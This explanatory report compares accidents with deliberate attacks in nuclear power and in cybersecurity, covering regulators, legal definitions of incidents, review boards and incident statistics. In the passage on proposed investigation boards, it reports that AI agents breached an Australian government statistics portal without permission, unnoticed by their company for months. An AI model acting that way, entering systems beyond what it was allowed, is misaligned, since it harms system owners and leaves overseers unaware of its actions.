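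Ordinary work can also cause conflicts. If technicians cut the power to part of a plant for maintenance, they may switch off its security cameras. INSAG recommends putting temporary security measures in place before the work starts.

The NRC's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 73.58, 2009) made it compulsory for operators to assess, before changing a plant's equipment, conditions or security, whether the change could harm safety, security or the emergency plan. This covers planned and unexpected changes, including maintenance, new procedures, different guard assignments and access restrictions. An operator that finds a possible conflict must tell the appropriate staff and compensate for the problem or reduce it.

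In the maintenance example, the planner would find that the work disables cameras and tell the security managers, who could post a guard until the power came back. If a new barrier would block a route that fire crews use, the assessment could lead the plant to move the barrier or add a gate that opens quickly. When a conflict has no such solution, INSAG advises choosing whatever minimises the overall risk to the public. This is sensible but hard to apply, because managers can estimate the chance of a fire but mostly cannot estimate the chance of an attack.

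The rule also applies only to changes, so an awkward door or barrier already in place in 2009 does not trigger an assessment until somebody wants to alter something. This matters because *The Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface*, the IAEA's 2021 account of a meeting in Vienna, reports that participants thought designers often consider security too late. Checking safety and security together early in the design could permanently remove some conflicts.

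The NRC's June 2026 proposal would delete 10 CFR 73.58 and replace it with a shorter duty elsewhere in the security rules. Operators would still have to evaluate and manage changes so that safety and security measures do not harm each other. The NRC says the remaining detail belongs in guidance, which plants can follow in their own way. The change would probably make little difference at a plant with an established procedure, but inspectors at a new plant would have less specific text to enforce.

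### One regulator or two

In Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, one body regulates both safety and security. Australia and France have one regulator for safety and another for security and the control of nuclear material. The IAEA's advisory groups report that single regulators are becoming more common. Even single regulators depend on intelligence agencies for information about threats and on the police when force is needed.

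The argument for a single regulator is that it can see where safety and security conflict before it writes a rule. At the 2018 Vienna meeting, some participants described single regulators that used safety and security experts together to prepare all their guidance. Others reported that safety and security staff can work in isolation from each other even within one regulator. Some also warned that operators get confused when regulators prescribe detailed steps for one subject and set only general goals for the other. A single regulator could also cause this confusion.

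The evidence does not show which arrangement works better. The IAEA's account records the views of officials and operators, many of whom were describing their own systems, and does not represent a consensus. The advisory groups concluded only that regulation "may be facilitated" by having safety and security staff in one organisation. Neither report compares the accident or security records of the two groups of countries. Such a comparison would be difficult because serious events are rare and countries differ in many ways besides the number of regulators. Both reports emphasise regular contact between safety and security staff, which can happen or be neglected under either arrangement.

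### Public safety findings and restricted security findings

Regulators and operators usually share what they learn about safety. If a valve fails at one plant, staff at other plants with the same valve can check theirs before it fails. Publishing safety findings also lets the public judge how well a plant is run. Security staff share what they know with only a small group, because a report on a weak fence or a poorly timed patrol would help an attacker. INSAG also warns that publicity about malicious acts may encourage similar ones.

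In the United States the restricted material includes "safeguards information", which is sensitive but not classified. Plants can currently store it only on computers not connected to a network, and can discuss it remotely only over NRC-approved equipment. The NRC's June proposal would allow staff to view it over suitably protected networks and discuss it using commercial encryption that meets federal standards. The commission argues that the present rules especially burden companies trying to build security into new reactor designs, because their engineers need the information early.

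Safety documents can contain security-sensitive information. For example, a probabilistic safety assessment can reveal a sequence of failures that leads to serious damage, which an attacker could use as a plan. INSAG therefore advises operators to protect such details, but some countries' laws require authorities to publish a new plant's preliminary safety report, which may describe its layout.

Secrecy can also harm security. The advisory groups concluded that the field shares too little information, and that it is less effective because people have a poorer understanding of the threat and the principles of protection. Participants at the Vienna meeting added that the "need to know" principle makes it harder for plants to share operating experience. A guard force may therefore repeat a mistake that another plant has already corrected. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a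 security regulator. They can comment on proposed rules, as Americans could this summer, but they can't see the full threat description or most of the findings that would show whether the rules are strict enough.

### Whether security work displaced safety inspection

More security work after 2001 could have left inspectors and plant managers with less time for preventing accidents. The NRC and IAEA documents on the changes contain no evidence that this happened, but that is weak reassurance because none of them is a study of that question. A proper test would compare the hours NRC inspectors spent on safety before and after 2001, and check whether plants took longer to fix safety problems as they hired more guards.

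At the lower estimate, the 2026 proposal would save $561 million, about $557 million for the industry and $3 million for the NRC. The NRC assigns none of these savings to safety. This is limited evidence of where the money would go, but if plant owners treat it the same way, spending on guards comes at least partly out of profits or customers' bills, and cutting it would not automatically pay for better pumps or more maintenance.

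## What cybersecurity laws and agencies count as an incident

In the United States, one commission regulates how nuclear plants guard against both accidents and attacks. Most computer networks have no such regulator, so officials can count on hearing about a failure only if a law requires someone to report it. Whether the law does depends on how it defines an "incident". Some definitions cover only unauthorized events, while others take an all-hazards approach, covering disruptions from any cause, including accidents, attacks and natural events.

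Suppose a security software company sends its customers a defective update that crashes computers at a government department, a bank, a hospital and an airline. Nobody has broken in, and the customers have agreed to automatic updates. CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused a very large outage of this kind in July 2024.

### American definitions and the question of permission

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) governs the computer systems of US federal agencies. It defines an incident as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system "without lawful authority", or an event that breaks a law or a security policy. Integrity means that the data stay accurate and unaltered, and availability means that the system works when people need it.

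The faulty update clearly harmed availability, but the vendor had the department's authority to install updates. The crash is therefore probably not an incident under the act unless somebody also broke a security rule, for example by skipping a required test. The act's wording leaves room to argue that permission to install an update is not permission to disable the machine, but it fits a break-in much more easily than a bug.

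The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) applies a similar test to organisations in sectors such as energy, health care and transport. A cyber incident must again occur without lawful authority, and it must do actual harm, not just threaten it. The act lets the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decide which incidents are serious enough to report. CISA's 2024 draft rule covers serious disruptions "regardless of cause", but only if they already meet the act's definition, so it still excludes ordinary accidents.

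CIRCIA also excludes events that somebody causes in good faith at the specific request of a system's owner. This fits hired testers who break something while looking for weaknesses, and perhaps a vendor installing an update under contract. Congress would hardly have needed the exclusion if authorised work never counted as an incident, so the act's treatment of accidents is less settled than the phrase "without lawful authority" suggests.

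The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, adopted its own rule in 2023. It requires companies to publicly disclose any material cybersecurity incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. The rule defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" that endangers the company's systems or data. When the SEC adopted the rule, it explained that an accident can be unauthorised, such as when a company exposes customers' data by mistake.

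The faulty update is a poor match for that example because a system crash, unlike a leak, doesn't expose data to unauthorized people. An airline that lost a lot of money because of the update would still have to include the loss in its financial reports, but it could treat the loss as ordinary business news.

American bank regulators chose a broader definition. Since 2022, a bank has had to tell its federal regulator about any computer-security incident that seriously disrupts its business. The rule requires actual harm to a system or its data and does not mention authority. The regulators' examples include a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages. So in the invented example, the bank would have to report the crash, but the hospital probably would not.

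### European definitions and the question of effect

The European Union's main cybersecurity law, a 2022 directive known as NIS2, mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. It defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or of services that depend on computer systems. The definition does not mention intent or permission. Organisations must report an incident if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to other people.

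NIS2 applies the same principle to prevention by requiring organisations to take an all-hazards approach, preparing for power cuts, fires and staff mistakes as well as intruders. Organisations report incidents in stages, and they must say in the first report, where applicable, whether they suspect a malicious act, but intent does not determine whether a report is due.

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. This covers accidents as well as attacks, because the EU defines security as a system's ability to withstand any event that might compromise it. DORA also defines a cyberattack separately, as a malicious incident, which implies that incidents need not be malicious.

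The EU's detailed rules under DORA still treat attacks more strictly. An accident that affects a critical service is "major", and so reportable, if it crosses at least two of several thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than two hours of downtime or losses above €100,000. A successful malicious intrusion into such a service is major if it could lead to a loss of data, even if it crosses no other threshold. A bank might therefore have to report an intrusion that customers never noticed, but not a short outage that affected many of them.

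The United Kingdom still uses regulations from 2018 based on an earlier EU directive. They define an incident by its adverse effect on the security of systems, again whatever the cause. The table shows how each set of rules applies to the faulty update.

| Rules | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Does the faulty update count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISMA | Federal agency | CISA | One hour after the agency's security team identifies it | Probably not |
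| CIRCIA (rule not yet final) | Critical infrastructure organisation | CISA | 72 hours | Probably not |
| SEC rule | Listed company | The public, through an SEC filing | Four business days after judging it material | Doubtful |
| US bank regulators' rule | Bank | Its federal regulator | 36 hours | Yes, if disruption is serious |
| NIS2 | Organisation in a listed sector | National response team or authority | First warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | Yes, if disruption is severe |
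| DORA | Financial firm | Financial supervisor | Four hours after classing it as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | Yes, if it is major |
| UK regulations of 2018 | Operator of an essential service | Sector regulator | 72 hours | Yes, if the effect on the service is significant |

### Which rules are in force

CIRCIA became law in March 2022, but it still has no final rule. The act gave CISA until autumn 2025 to finish one, according to the timetable in the law firm Wiley's alert *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA invited more comments in February 2026 and held public meetings in June. In September, Fein, Skeath and Leslie wrote in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) that the rule might "finally be taking shape".

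CISA sent the final version of its incident reporting rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and it was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The rule would require covered organisations to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a reportable one has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Many commenters on the draft asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork, so CISA was under little pressure to add accidental outages.

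NIS2 binds organisations through national laws, which EU countries had to pass by October 2024. That process was still under way in February 2026, according to *Incident Reporting* (2026) by CERT.at, Austria's national computer emergency team. Austria's own law was due to take effect later that year. Until a country's new law applies, its older rules continue, which also cover accidents but apply to fewer organisations. DORA is a regulation, not a directive like NIS2, so it took effect across the EU on one date.

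The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update the 2018 regulations. The bill would cover more organisations, including large data centres and companies that run other firms' computer systems, and would require a first report within 24 hours. It was still before Parliament in October 2026. Most of the recent additions concern attackers. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in August the government was considering a ban on buying from risky suppliers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October intended to help the government learn how cybersecurity incidents involving AI happen and how to stop them recurring. The amendment could also cover accidents, depending on how ministers define such an incident.

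### What CISA and ENISA do

Congress created CISA in 2018 as part of the Department of Homeland Security. It helps to protect federal civilian networks and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, including against physical dangers. That role allows it to deal with accidents, and it published advice during the CrowdStrike outage, but its reporting system is built around attacks. The form that CISA introduced in November 2026 asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), hacking or an insider threat. As Mascellino describes, it also uses the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a framework that catalogues attackers' behaviour, so somebody reporting the faulty CrowdStrike update would have little to enter.

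ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises governments, runs exercises and helps develop security certificates for products, but does not license or fine anyone. Under NIS2, each country sends it an anonymised summary of reported incidents every three months. ENISA publishes figures by reported root cause, such as system failure, human error or malicious action. CERT.at points out that for years, system failures far outnumbered malicious actions in those figures. The comparison is possible because the figures cover accidents as well as attacks.

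Under an EU procedure in place since 2025, ENISA can also review a serious incident after the fact if the European Commission or a network of national crisis officials requests it and the countries concerned approve. The procedure uses NIS2's test for a serious incident, so a failed update could qualify.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States had a review body before the EU did. President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and DHS set it up in February 2022. It brought together senior officials and technology executives to draw public lessons from important events. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the board was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The transport board normally hands the lead to the FBI if a crash turns out to be deliberate, but the cyber board mostly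 reviewed deliberate attacks.

The U.S. Cyber Safety Review Board took up four subjects in three years. The first was Log4j, a widely used free software tool with a flaw that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. The second was Lapsus$, a hacker group that extorted money from its victims. The third was an intrusion into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service that became public in July 2023 (CISA, 2024). The fourth was Salt Typhoon, a China-linked campaign against American telecoms companies.

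So three of the four reviews concerned attacks. The Log4j review is harder to classify. Nobody had planted the flaw, but it became a national problem because attackers could exploit it, so it would be a stretch to call that review an accident investigation. None of the four dealt with an outage without an attacker, and the board did not review the CrowdStrike failure, although the board was operating at the time. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but an accident investigator would not have chosen these four.

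Legal wording only partly explains the choice. DHS's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* says the board will meet after significant cyber incidents that lead the government to form a special coordination group. A 2016 presidential directive sets the terms for those groups. Its definition of a cyber incident includes exploitable weaknesses, which fits Log4j well. The definition also leaves out the phrase "without lawful authority", and the directive would probably not have ruled out a severe accidental outage.

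DHS's draft *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have made the board permanent and let the president, the secretary of homeland security or two-thirds of the board's members convene it at any time. That would have left even more room to examine accidents. Where officials have this much discretion, their priorities probably matter more than the definition of an incident. At a January 2024 hearing on the board, published by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs as *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), Senator Gary Peters began his opening remarks with foreign adversaries.

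The Cyber Safety Review Board was also small and fairly weak. It was advisory, and CISA funded and staffed it. According to its *Review of Inaugural Proceedings* (2023), it relied on voluntary interviews for its first review. It could manage only about one investigation a year, so it had to leave out almost all incidents, including most attacks.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board and every other DHS advisory committee. Government Executive's *Senators urge DHS to reinstate disbanded cyber review board* (2025) gives the official reason as eliminating "misuse of resources". The dismissal stopped the board's investigation into the Salt Typhoon hacks of at least nine large telecoms companies. Four Democratic senators asked DHS to reinstate the board, arguing that its absence was denying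 the public a fuller account of the hacks (The Record, *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board*). Closing the board therefore reduced attention to attacks without increasing attention to accidents.

### Proposals for a new board

Congress has not yet created a successor. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill that Senator Ed Markey introduced in September 2026 to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Its five members would investigate hacks by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when the hacks affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and could also examine near misses. Unlike the old board, it could compel witnesses to testify. It would not assign legal blame, which should make companies somewhat more willing to cooperate.

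Some of these hacks are accidents in the sense that nobody intended the harm. According to Johnson, OpenAI has confirmed that in June its agents breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach only in August, which suggests that nobody there had planned it. Because the agents entered the system without permission, the breach would still meet the American test of "without lawful authority". The faulty update probably would not, although it could do far more damage.

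Members of both parties made a second proposal in November. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links it to a series of technology outages. A board with authority over outages as well as hacks would be closer to the transport model than the old board was.

### Whether cyber agencies should specialise

The best reason to concentrate on attacks is that attackers adapt. A criminal group that succeeds at one hospital may try the same method at another the next day, so a quick report from the first can protect the second. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official whom Mascellino quotes, made this point when he said that "one organization's detection is another's protection". A faulty update involves no attacker seeking new victims, and its vendor usually knows who received it and has strong commercial reasons to send a fix. Investigating attacks and accidents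 also takes different skills, since analysts who trace malware are not necessarily good at finding out why a company's testing failed.

Other regulators also cover some outages. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires telecoms carriers to report any outage, whatever the cause, that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes (for example, 30,000 users for 30 minutes). Bank regulators collect reports on failed upgrades. If CISA also required reports of every serious accident, companies might have to report the same outage to two agencies, and CISA's staff would have more reports to sort through during an attack.

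But these regulators each cover one industry, while a single software vendor can have customers in nearly all of those industries. After the faulty update, the FCC would hear about failures in telephone service and the bank regulators about failures at banks. No American agency would have a standing duty to combine those reports with the hospital's and the airline's, or to find out how the vendor came to release the update. The main account might then be the vendor's own. Vendors often publish useful accounts, but the risk of lawsuits from customers who lost money gives them a reason to leave things out. Markey makes a similar complaint about AI companies, which largely control the investigation of their own agents' hacks.

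Organisations also often do not know at first whether they are dealing with a fault or an attack. In October 2026 the Pentagon was investigating whether a cyberattack had caused freezers to fail on military bases, according to Nextgov. Under CIRCIA, the 72-hour reporting period would begin only once an organisation reasonably believed that it had suffered a reportable incident. If it honestly mistook sabotage for a bug, it would have no duty to tell CISA. NIS2 avoids this problem by requiring organisations to report an incident without first establishing its cause, and to say in the report if they suspect malice. An all-hazards reporting rule can therefore also help to catch attackers.

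The reasons to specialise apply more strongly to investigation than to reporting. A government could collect short reports of all severe disruptions and still send attacks to one team of investigators and accidents to another. The reports would take companies some time, and the United States would need to create a team for accidental failures that cross industries, since it does not have one.

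## Counts of nuclear accidents, thefts and sabotage

The IAEA records nuclear accidents and nuclear theft in separate systems, and neither covers the sabotage of a plant. Governments rate accidents on the INES scale and report lost, stolen and smuggled material to the Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB). Comparing the harm from accidents and attacks therefore requires combining both sets of records and adding the sabotage cases that researchers and journalists have documented.

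### Three reactor accidents

INES has seven levels. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Officials rate an event on how much radiation reached people or the environment, how badly the barriers inside the plant failed and how many layers of protection the plant lost, then assign it the highest of the three ratings.

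The table covers the three best-known reactor accidents. One petabecquerel (PBq) is a million billion radioactive decays per second. Iodine-131 and caesium-137 usually matter most for public health.

| Accident | INES level | Iodine-131 released | Caesium-137 released | Official estimates of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 5 | Under 0.001 PBq | Negligible | None |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 7 | About 1,760 PBq | About 85 PBq | 30 within months; up to about 9,000 later cancer deaths |
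| Fukushima, 2011 | 7 | 100–500 PBq | 6–20 PBq | One from radiation; more than 2,300 linked to evacuation and other hardship |

At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, about half of one reactor's core melted, but the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. The NRC estimates that about two million people nearby received an average dose of one millirem, about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The accident is rated INES level 5 because of the damage inside the plant. The Goiânia accident, which killed four people, has the same rating, so an INES level is a poor guide to the number of deaths.

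Estimates of Chernobyl's death toll depend on which deaths one counts. Two workers died from the explosion and 28 from acute radiation sickness within months. By 2005, a group of United Nations agencies and governments attributed fewer than 50 deaths directly to radiation. It also projected up to 4,000 eventual cancer deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people, and the World Health Organization added about 5,000 among residents who received lower doses. Researchers make such projections by assuming that risk stays proportional to dose even at very low doses, then multiplying that small risk by millions of people. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation considers this method too uncertain and declines to give a figure.

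Nobody died of acute radiation sickness at Fukushima, where a tsunami had knocked out the plant's power. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted, for compensation purposes, that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer. Local authorities in Fukushima Prefecture have also certified more than 2,300 "disaster-related" deaths, which happened later from causes such as exhaustion or interrupted medical care. Some of these deaths would have happened without the nuclear accident. But the total is higher than in Miyagi and Iwate prefectures combined, where the tsunami itself killed far more people, so the evacuation and long displacement probably explain much of the difference. A release caused by saboteurs would also force people to leave, so better evacuation planning would reduce deaths from attacks as well as accidents.

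### Lost and stolen material

Countries reported 4,626 incidents to the ITDB from 1993 to 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA judged that 359 of these, or 8%, were connected, or likely connected, with trafficking or malicious use, and that 3,147 were not. The other 1,120 are undetermined, which the IAEA defines as meaning that the reporting country gave too little information to decide. If all of those were also connected with trafficking or malicious use, the share would be 32%.

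Countries reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports about earlier events. Since 2007 the number has varied around 180 a year. Three of the 2024 incidents were likely to be related to trafficking or malicious use, according to the IAEA (2025). The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025) reports that none of the three involved plutonium, highly enriched uranium or the most dangerous class of radioactive source, and that authorities seized the material in all three.

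Most incidents without a malicious link involve people who disposed of a source improperly, shipped one without permission or found a lost one. Some sources end up in scrap metal, and Physics Today notes that manufacturers have turned such scrap into goods contaminated with cobalt-60. The main international record of nuclear security failures therefore consists largely of accidents and carelessness.

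Even thefts mostly fall outside the malicious category. The database contains 730 thefts or attempted thefts, and the IAEA has confirmed a trafficking link for nearly 4% of them. About 400 happened during transport, and the material from more than 59% of those is still missing. Like the men at Goiânia, a thief who steals a van may not know it contains radioactive material. Of the 20 thefts reported in 2024, 18 involved industrial sources from the two least dangerous of the IAEA's five categories.

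The share of incidents counted as malicious also depends on definitions. An IAEA fact sheet for 1993–2004 reported just over 650 incidents and described about half as criminal, compared with the 8% that the agency now links to trafficking or malicious use. The difference does not mean that crime has collapsed, because the older figure counted any theft or illegal possession, whatever the purpose, and according to the American Nuclear Society the IAEA has widened the database since it began. A critic could make attackers look like a large or small part of the problem by choosing the older or newer figure.

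### Material that could be used in a bomb

Very few incidents involve highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In *Beyond Crises*, Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, reproduces an IAEA list of 18 such incidents that governments confirmed between 1993 and 2007. In total, they involved about 7.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 0.37 kilograms of plutonium. Three cases, in St Petersburg, Prague and Moscow in 1994 and 1995, account for 94% of the uranium, and one seizure at Munich airport accounts for nearly all the plutonium. Three of the 18 were accidental losses, including a package thrown away by mistake in New Jersey.

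Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2016) point out in *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* that none of the reported seizures was large enough for a nuclear explosion. They add that an attempted theft of 18.5 kilograms from a Russian facility in 1998 may have come close, depending on how enriched the uranium was.

The IAEA's list is incomplete. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* includes three seizures of highly enriched uranium in Russia that the list omits, of 1.5 kilograms in 1992 and of 1.8 and 4.5 kilograms in 1993. The first is older than the IAEA's records, and Russia has not confirmed the other two. Including them would roughly double the list's total for highly enriched uranium, though some of it was less enriched than the rest.

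The IAEA stopped publishing updates to the list after 2008, but seizures continued. In 2010 Georgian agents seized about 18 grams. In 2011 police in Moldova arrested people who had 4.4 grams of uranium and claimed they could supply nine kilograms. The uranium resembled samples seized in Bulgaria in 1999 and Paris in 2001, which led Bunn and colleagues to suggest that smugglers have had a larger stolen stock since the 1990s. If so, the amount stolen could be kilograms, although the seizures total only grams.

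Poor accounting makes it hard to know how much material has gone missing. In reports from 1996 onwards, the US government listed 2.8 tonnes of plutonium and 3.2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium as unaccounted for, more than 700 times the amount on the IAEA's list. Bunn considers it very likely that nobody stole any of it and that the gap comes from waste and overestimates of past production, but the accounts are too poor for anyone to be sure.

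In the mid-1960s, hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium appeared to be missing from a company in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Bunn thinks the evidence on balance suggests that senior managers passed it to Israel, though he doubts anyone will ever know for certain. If he is right, this theft, which no international database records, was far larger than all the confirmed ones.

### Sabotage and break-ins

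No international system collects cases of sabotage, so the list below, which draws mainly on Bunn's work, is certainly not complete.

| Site and year | What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Koeberg power plant, South Africa, 1982 | An insider set off explosives on the reactor's pressure vessel | No release, because the reactor had no fuel yet |
| Ignalina power plant, Lithuania, 1992 | An employee put a virus into the plant's computers | No release |
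| Pelindaba, South Africa, 2007 | Two armed teams broke into a site that stores hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium | A worker shot; the attackers left without meeting the guards |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, around 2010 | The Stuxnet virus interfered with the centrifuges | Damaged equipment |
| Doel power plant, Belgium, 2014 | Somebody drained the lubricating oil from a turbine | A badly damaged turbine and about four months without power from the reactor |
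| South Korea's nuclear operator, 2014 | Hackers stole blueprints and employees' data | No access to reactor controls |

Protesters broke into the American Y-12 weapons site in 2012. Armed forces have attacked nuclear plants during wars, and Vindobona's *IAEA Expresses Concern* (2026) describes the most recent case, a drone attack on Zaporizhzhya. According to Bunn, terrorist teams scouted Russian nuclear weapon storage sites in 2001, and apparently the trains that carry the weapons. Bunn and colleagues also mention computer incidents at American nuclear plants that disabled systems important to safety for hours.

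None of the cases in the table caused a known release that harmed the public, partly because some of the attackers did not want one. The Koeberg bomber meant to raise an alarm and chose a reactor without fuel. The Ignalina employee reportedly planted the virus to earn a reward for finding it. These cases show that an insider can reach sensitive equipment, but they are little evidence of how well a plant would cope with someone who wanted to cause a meltdown.

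Bunn says in lecture slides that insiders were involved in the known thefts of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and in most acts of sabotage. Fences and gate guards do little to stop someone who already has a pass. Some measures against insiders, such as requiring two people to be present for sensitive work, can also catch honest mistakes.

### Why low counts are hard to interpret

Reporting to the ITDB is voluntary, and only 34 of its 145 member countries reported anything in 2025. The other 111 may have had no incidents, or they may not have found or reported them. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Efforts to Maintain and Improve the Highest Level of Nuclear Security* explains that details of individual incidents are confidential to protect the countries that take part, so the public cannot check. The number of seizures also depends on police work, not just on the amount of crime. Smugglers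 who found a real buyer would not appear in the count, and the IAEA does not know how many have.

Large accidents are harder to hide because radiation from a reactor can cross borders and set off alarms in other countries, as it did after Chernobyl. Knowledge of smaller accidents depends on governments' willingness to report them, so the INES record is also incomplete at the lower levels.

A low count can result from good protection. Seizures of kilograms of bomb material were concentrated in the first half of the 1990s, when security at former Soviet sites was at its weakest. Since then, countries have repaired large holes in fences and installed detectors at scores of sites, and by 2016 thirty of the 57 countries that once held such material had eliminated it. The drop in seizures does not show that this work was unnecessary.

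But some poorly protected sites have also had few or no recorded incidents. Bunn describes a foreign site that American officials visited between 2005 and 2010. It held highly enriched uranium in the category needing the strictest protection, but had no perimeter fence, intrusion sensors, video surveillance or vehicle barriers. A veteran American security expert told Bunn that the United States had avoided the theft of a nuclear weapon before 1973 only because "no one ever tried to take one".

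Bunn argues that American nuclear security has improved in bursts after shocks, such as the attack on the 1972 Munich Olympics, and weakened again as complacency returned in quiet periods. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and with Cold War tension rising, the public in the 1980s focused on reactor safety and nuclear war, and there was little discussion of terrorism. This is some evidence that accidents can draw attention away from attackers. But the US Department of Energy still spent an estimated $1.5 billion on better physical security in the few years after a 1985 review, though its security budgets later fell again.

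The main problem with counting the largest events is that there are so few. The Soviet Union connected the first nuclear power station to a grid in 1954, and in the 72 years since, no terrorist or saboteur has caused a release on the scale of Chernobyl or set off a nuclear bomb. If such attacks happened at a constant average rate of one in 24 years, the chance of seeing none by now would be e^(−3), or about 5%, so the record is good evidence against a higher rate but not against a much lower one. There have been only two level 7 accidents in the same period, which by the same 5% test is consistent with anything from about one in 11 years to one in 200.

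### Recorded harm and the worst possible attack

Accidents have caused nearly all the recorded harm from civil nuclear power. Their toll includes thousands of projected cancer deaths, thousands of deaths after evacuation and large areas of contaminated land. The known sabotage cases cost money and frightened people but exposed nobody to dangerous radiation. A safety and security budget allocated in proportion to past deaths would go almost entirely to accidents.

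Bunn and colleagues distinguish three kinds of nuclear terrorism. A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material, might kill nobody in the short term but cost billions of dollars. Sabotage of a nuclear facility would probably do more harm. A nuclear explosion in a city would be by far the worst, but also the hardest to achieve.

The higher official projections for Chernobyl and the certified deaths in Fukushima add up to about 11,300 deaths, or 157 a year since 1954. Roughly, a terrorist nuclear bomb that killed 100,000 people would match that toll if it happened about once in 640 years. If the Chernobyl figure includes only deaths directly attributed to radiation, the accident toll falls to about 33 a year, and the bomb would match it at about once in 3,000 years. The record rules out only rates above about one explosion in 24 years, so it cannot show which risk is larger.

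The bomb scenario is mainly a reason to guard plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Most power plants hold no fuel that could be made into a bomb without further enrichment or reprocessing, so the worst attack on them would be sabotage, which could release only the radioactive material that an accident could also release. Saboteurs might release more of it by disabling several safety systems at once, but the gap between the worst accident and the worst attack is much smaller at these plants than at a store of bomb material. The best division of effort between accidents and attacks therefore probably differs between kinds of nuclear site.

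## Counts of software failures and cyberattacks

Computer networks fail far more often than nuclear plants, so counts of cyber incidents should be better evidence of how much harm comes from accidents and how much from attacks. The fullest public counts come from the European Union, where the law requires many organisations to report serious disruptions whatever the cause. In most years, users lost more hours of service to accidents than to attacks. But the totals depend heavily on who had to report, and one very large incident can determine which category is larger that year.

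### Telecoms outages in 2024

For more than a decade, EU law required telecoms companies to tell their national regulator about any incident that significantly affected their services. Each year, each regulator sent ENISA a summary of the most serious incidents, using EU-wide thresholds. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) counts 188 incidents for 2024, the most since the series began in 2012.

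These figures cover only major incidents, because small faults are not reported to ENISA. The regulators also agreed to concentrate on interruptions of service, so the figures would probably leave out a case in which a spy quietly copied call records. Of the 188 incidents, 178 were outages, and only four harmed a service in some other way, such as by exposing what customers sent.

ENISA measures the harm in user hours lost, which is the number of users an outage affected multiplied by its length in hours.

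| Root cause | Incidents | Share of incidents | User hours lost (millions) | Average per incident (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 | 60% | 548 | 4.8 |
| Human error | 35 | 19% | 402 | 11.5 |
| Natural events | 25 | 13% | 605 | 24.2 |
| Malicious action | 15 | 8% | 184 | 12.3 |

Accidents accounted for 92% of the incidents and 89% of the 1,743 million lost user hours. The average malicious incident caused two and a half times as many lost user hours as the average system failure, but there were too few malicious incidents to make up much of the total. Suppliers and other outside parties caused 65 of the incidents, only two of which were malicious.

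Faulty software changes and updates lost the most user hours of any technical cause. The report gives the loss as 515 million user hours in its summary and 524 million in a later chapter. The higher figure matches the breakdown, which lists 183 million hours under system failure and 341 million under human error. The same kind of mistake can thus be put in either category, probably depending on whether the company blamed the software or the person who installed it. Both categories are accidents, so this does not affect the comparison with attacks, but it would mislead anyone choosing between better software testing and better staff training.

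Almost all the user hours that telecoms lost to malicious acts in 2024 were lost to physical damage or theft rather than hacking. Three cases of arson accounted for 93 million hours, seven deliberate cable cuts for 61 million and three cable thefts for 30 million, which add up to the whole malicious total of 184 million. The thefts are hard to classify because somebody who steals cable, like the men who took the source at Goiânia, probably wants to sell the metal and does not care about the outage.

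Some protections work whatever the cause of a failure. Cable cuts featured in 41 incidents, which caused 331 million lost user hours. Builders and others cut cables by mistake in 14 of these, storms and floods broke more, and vandals cut seven. A second cable along a different route would keep a service running after any such break, although a determined saboteur could cut both.

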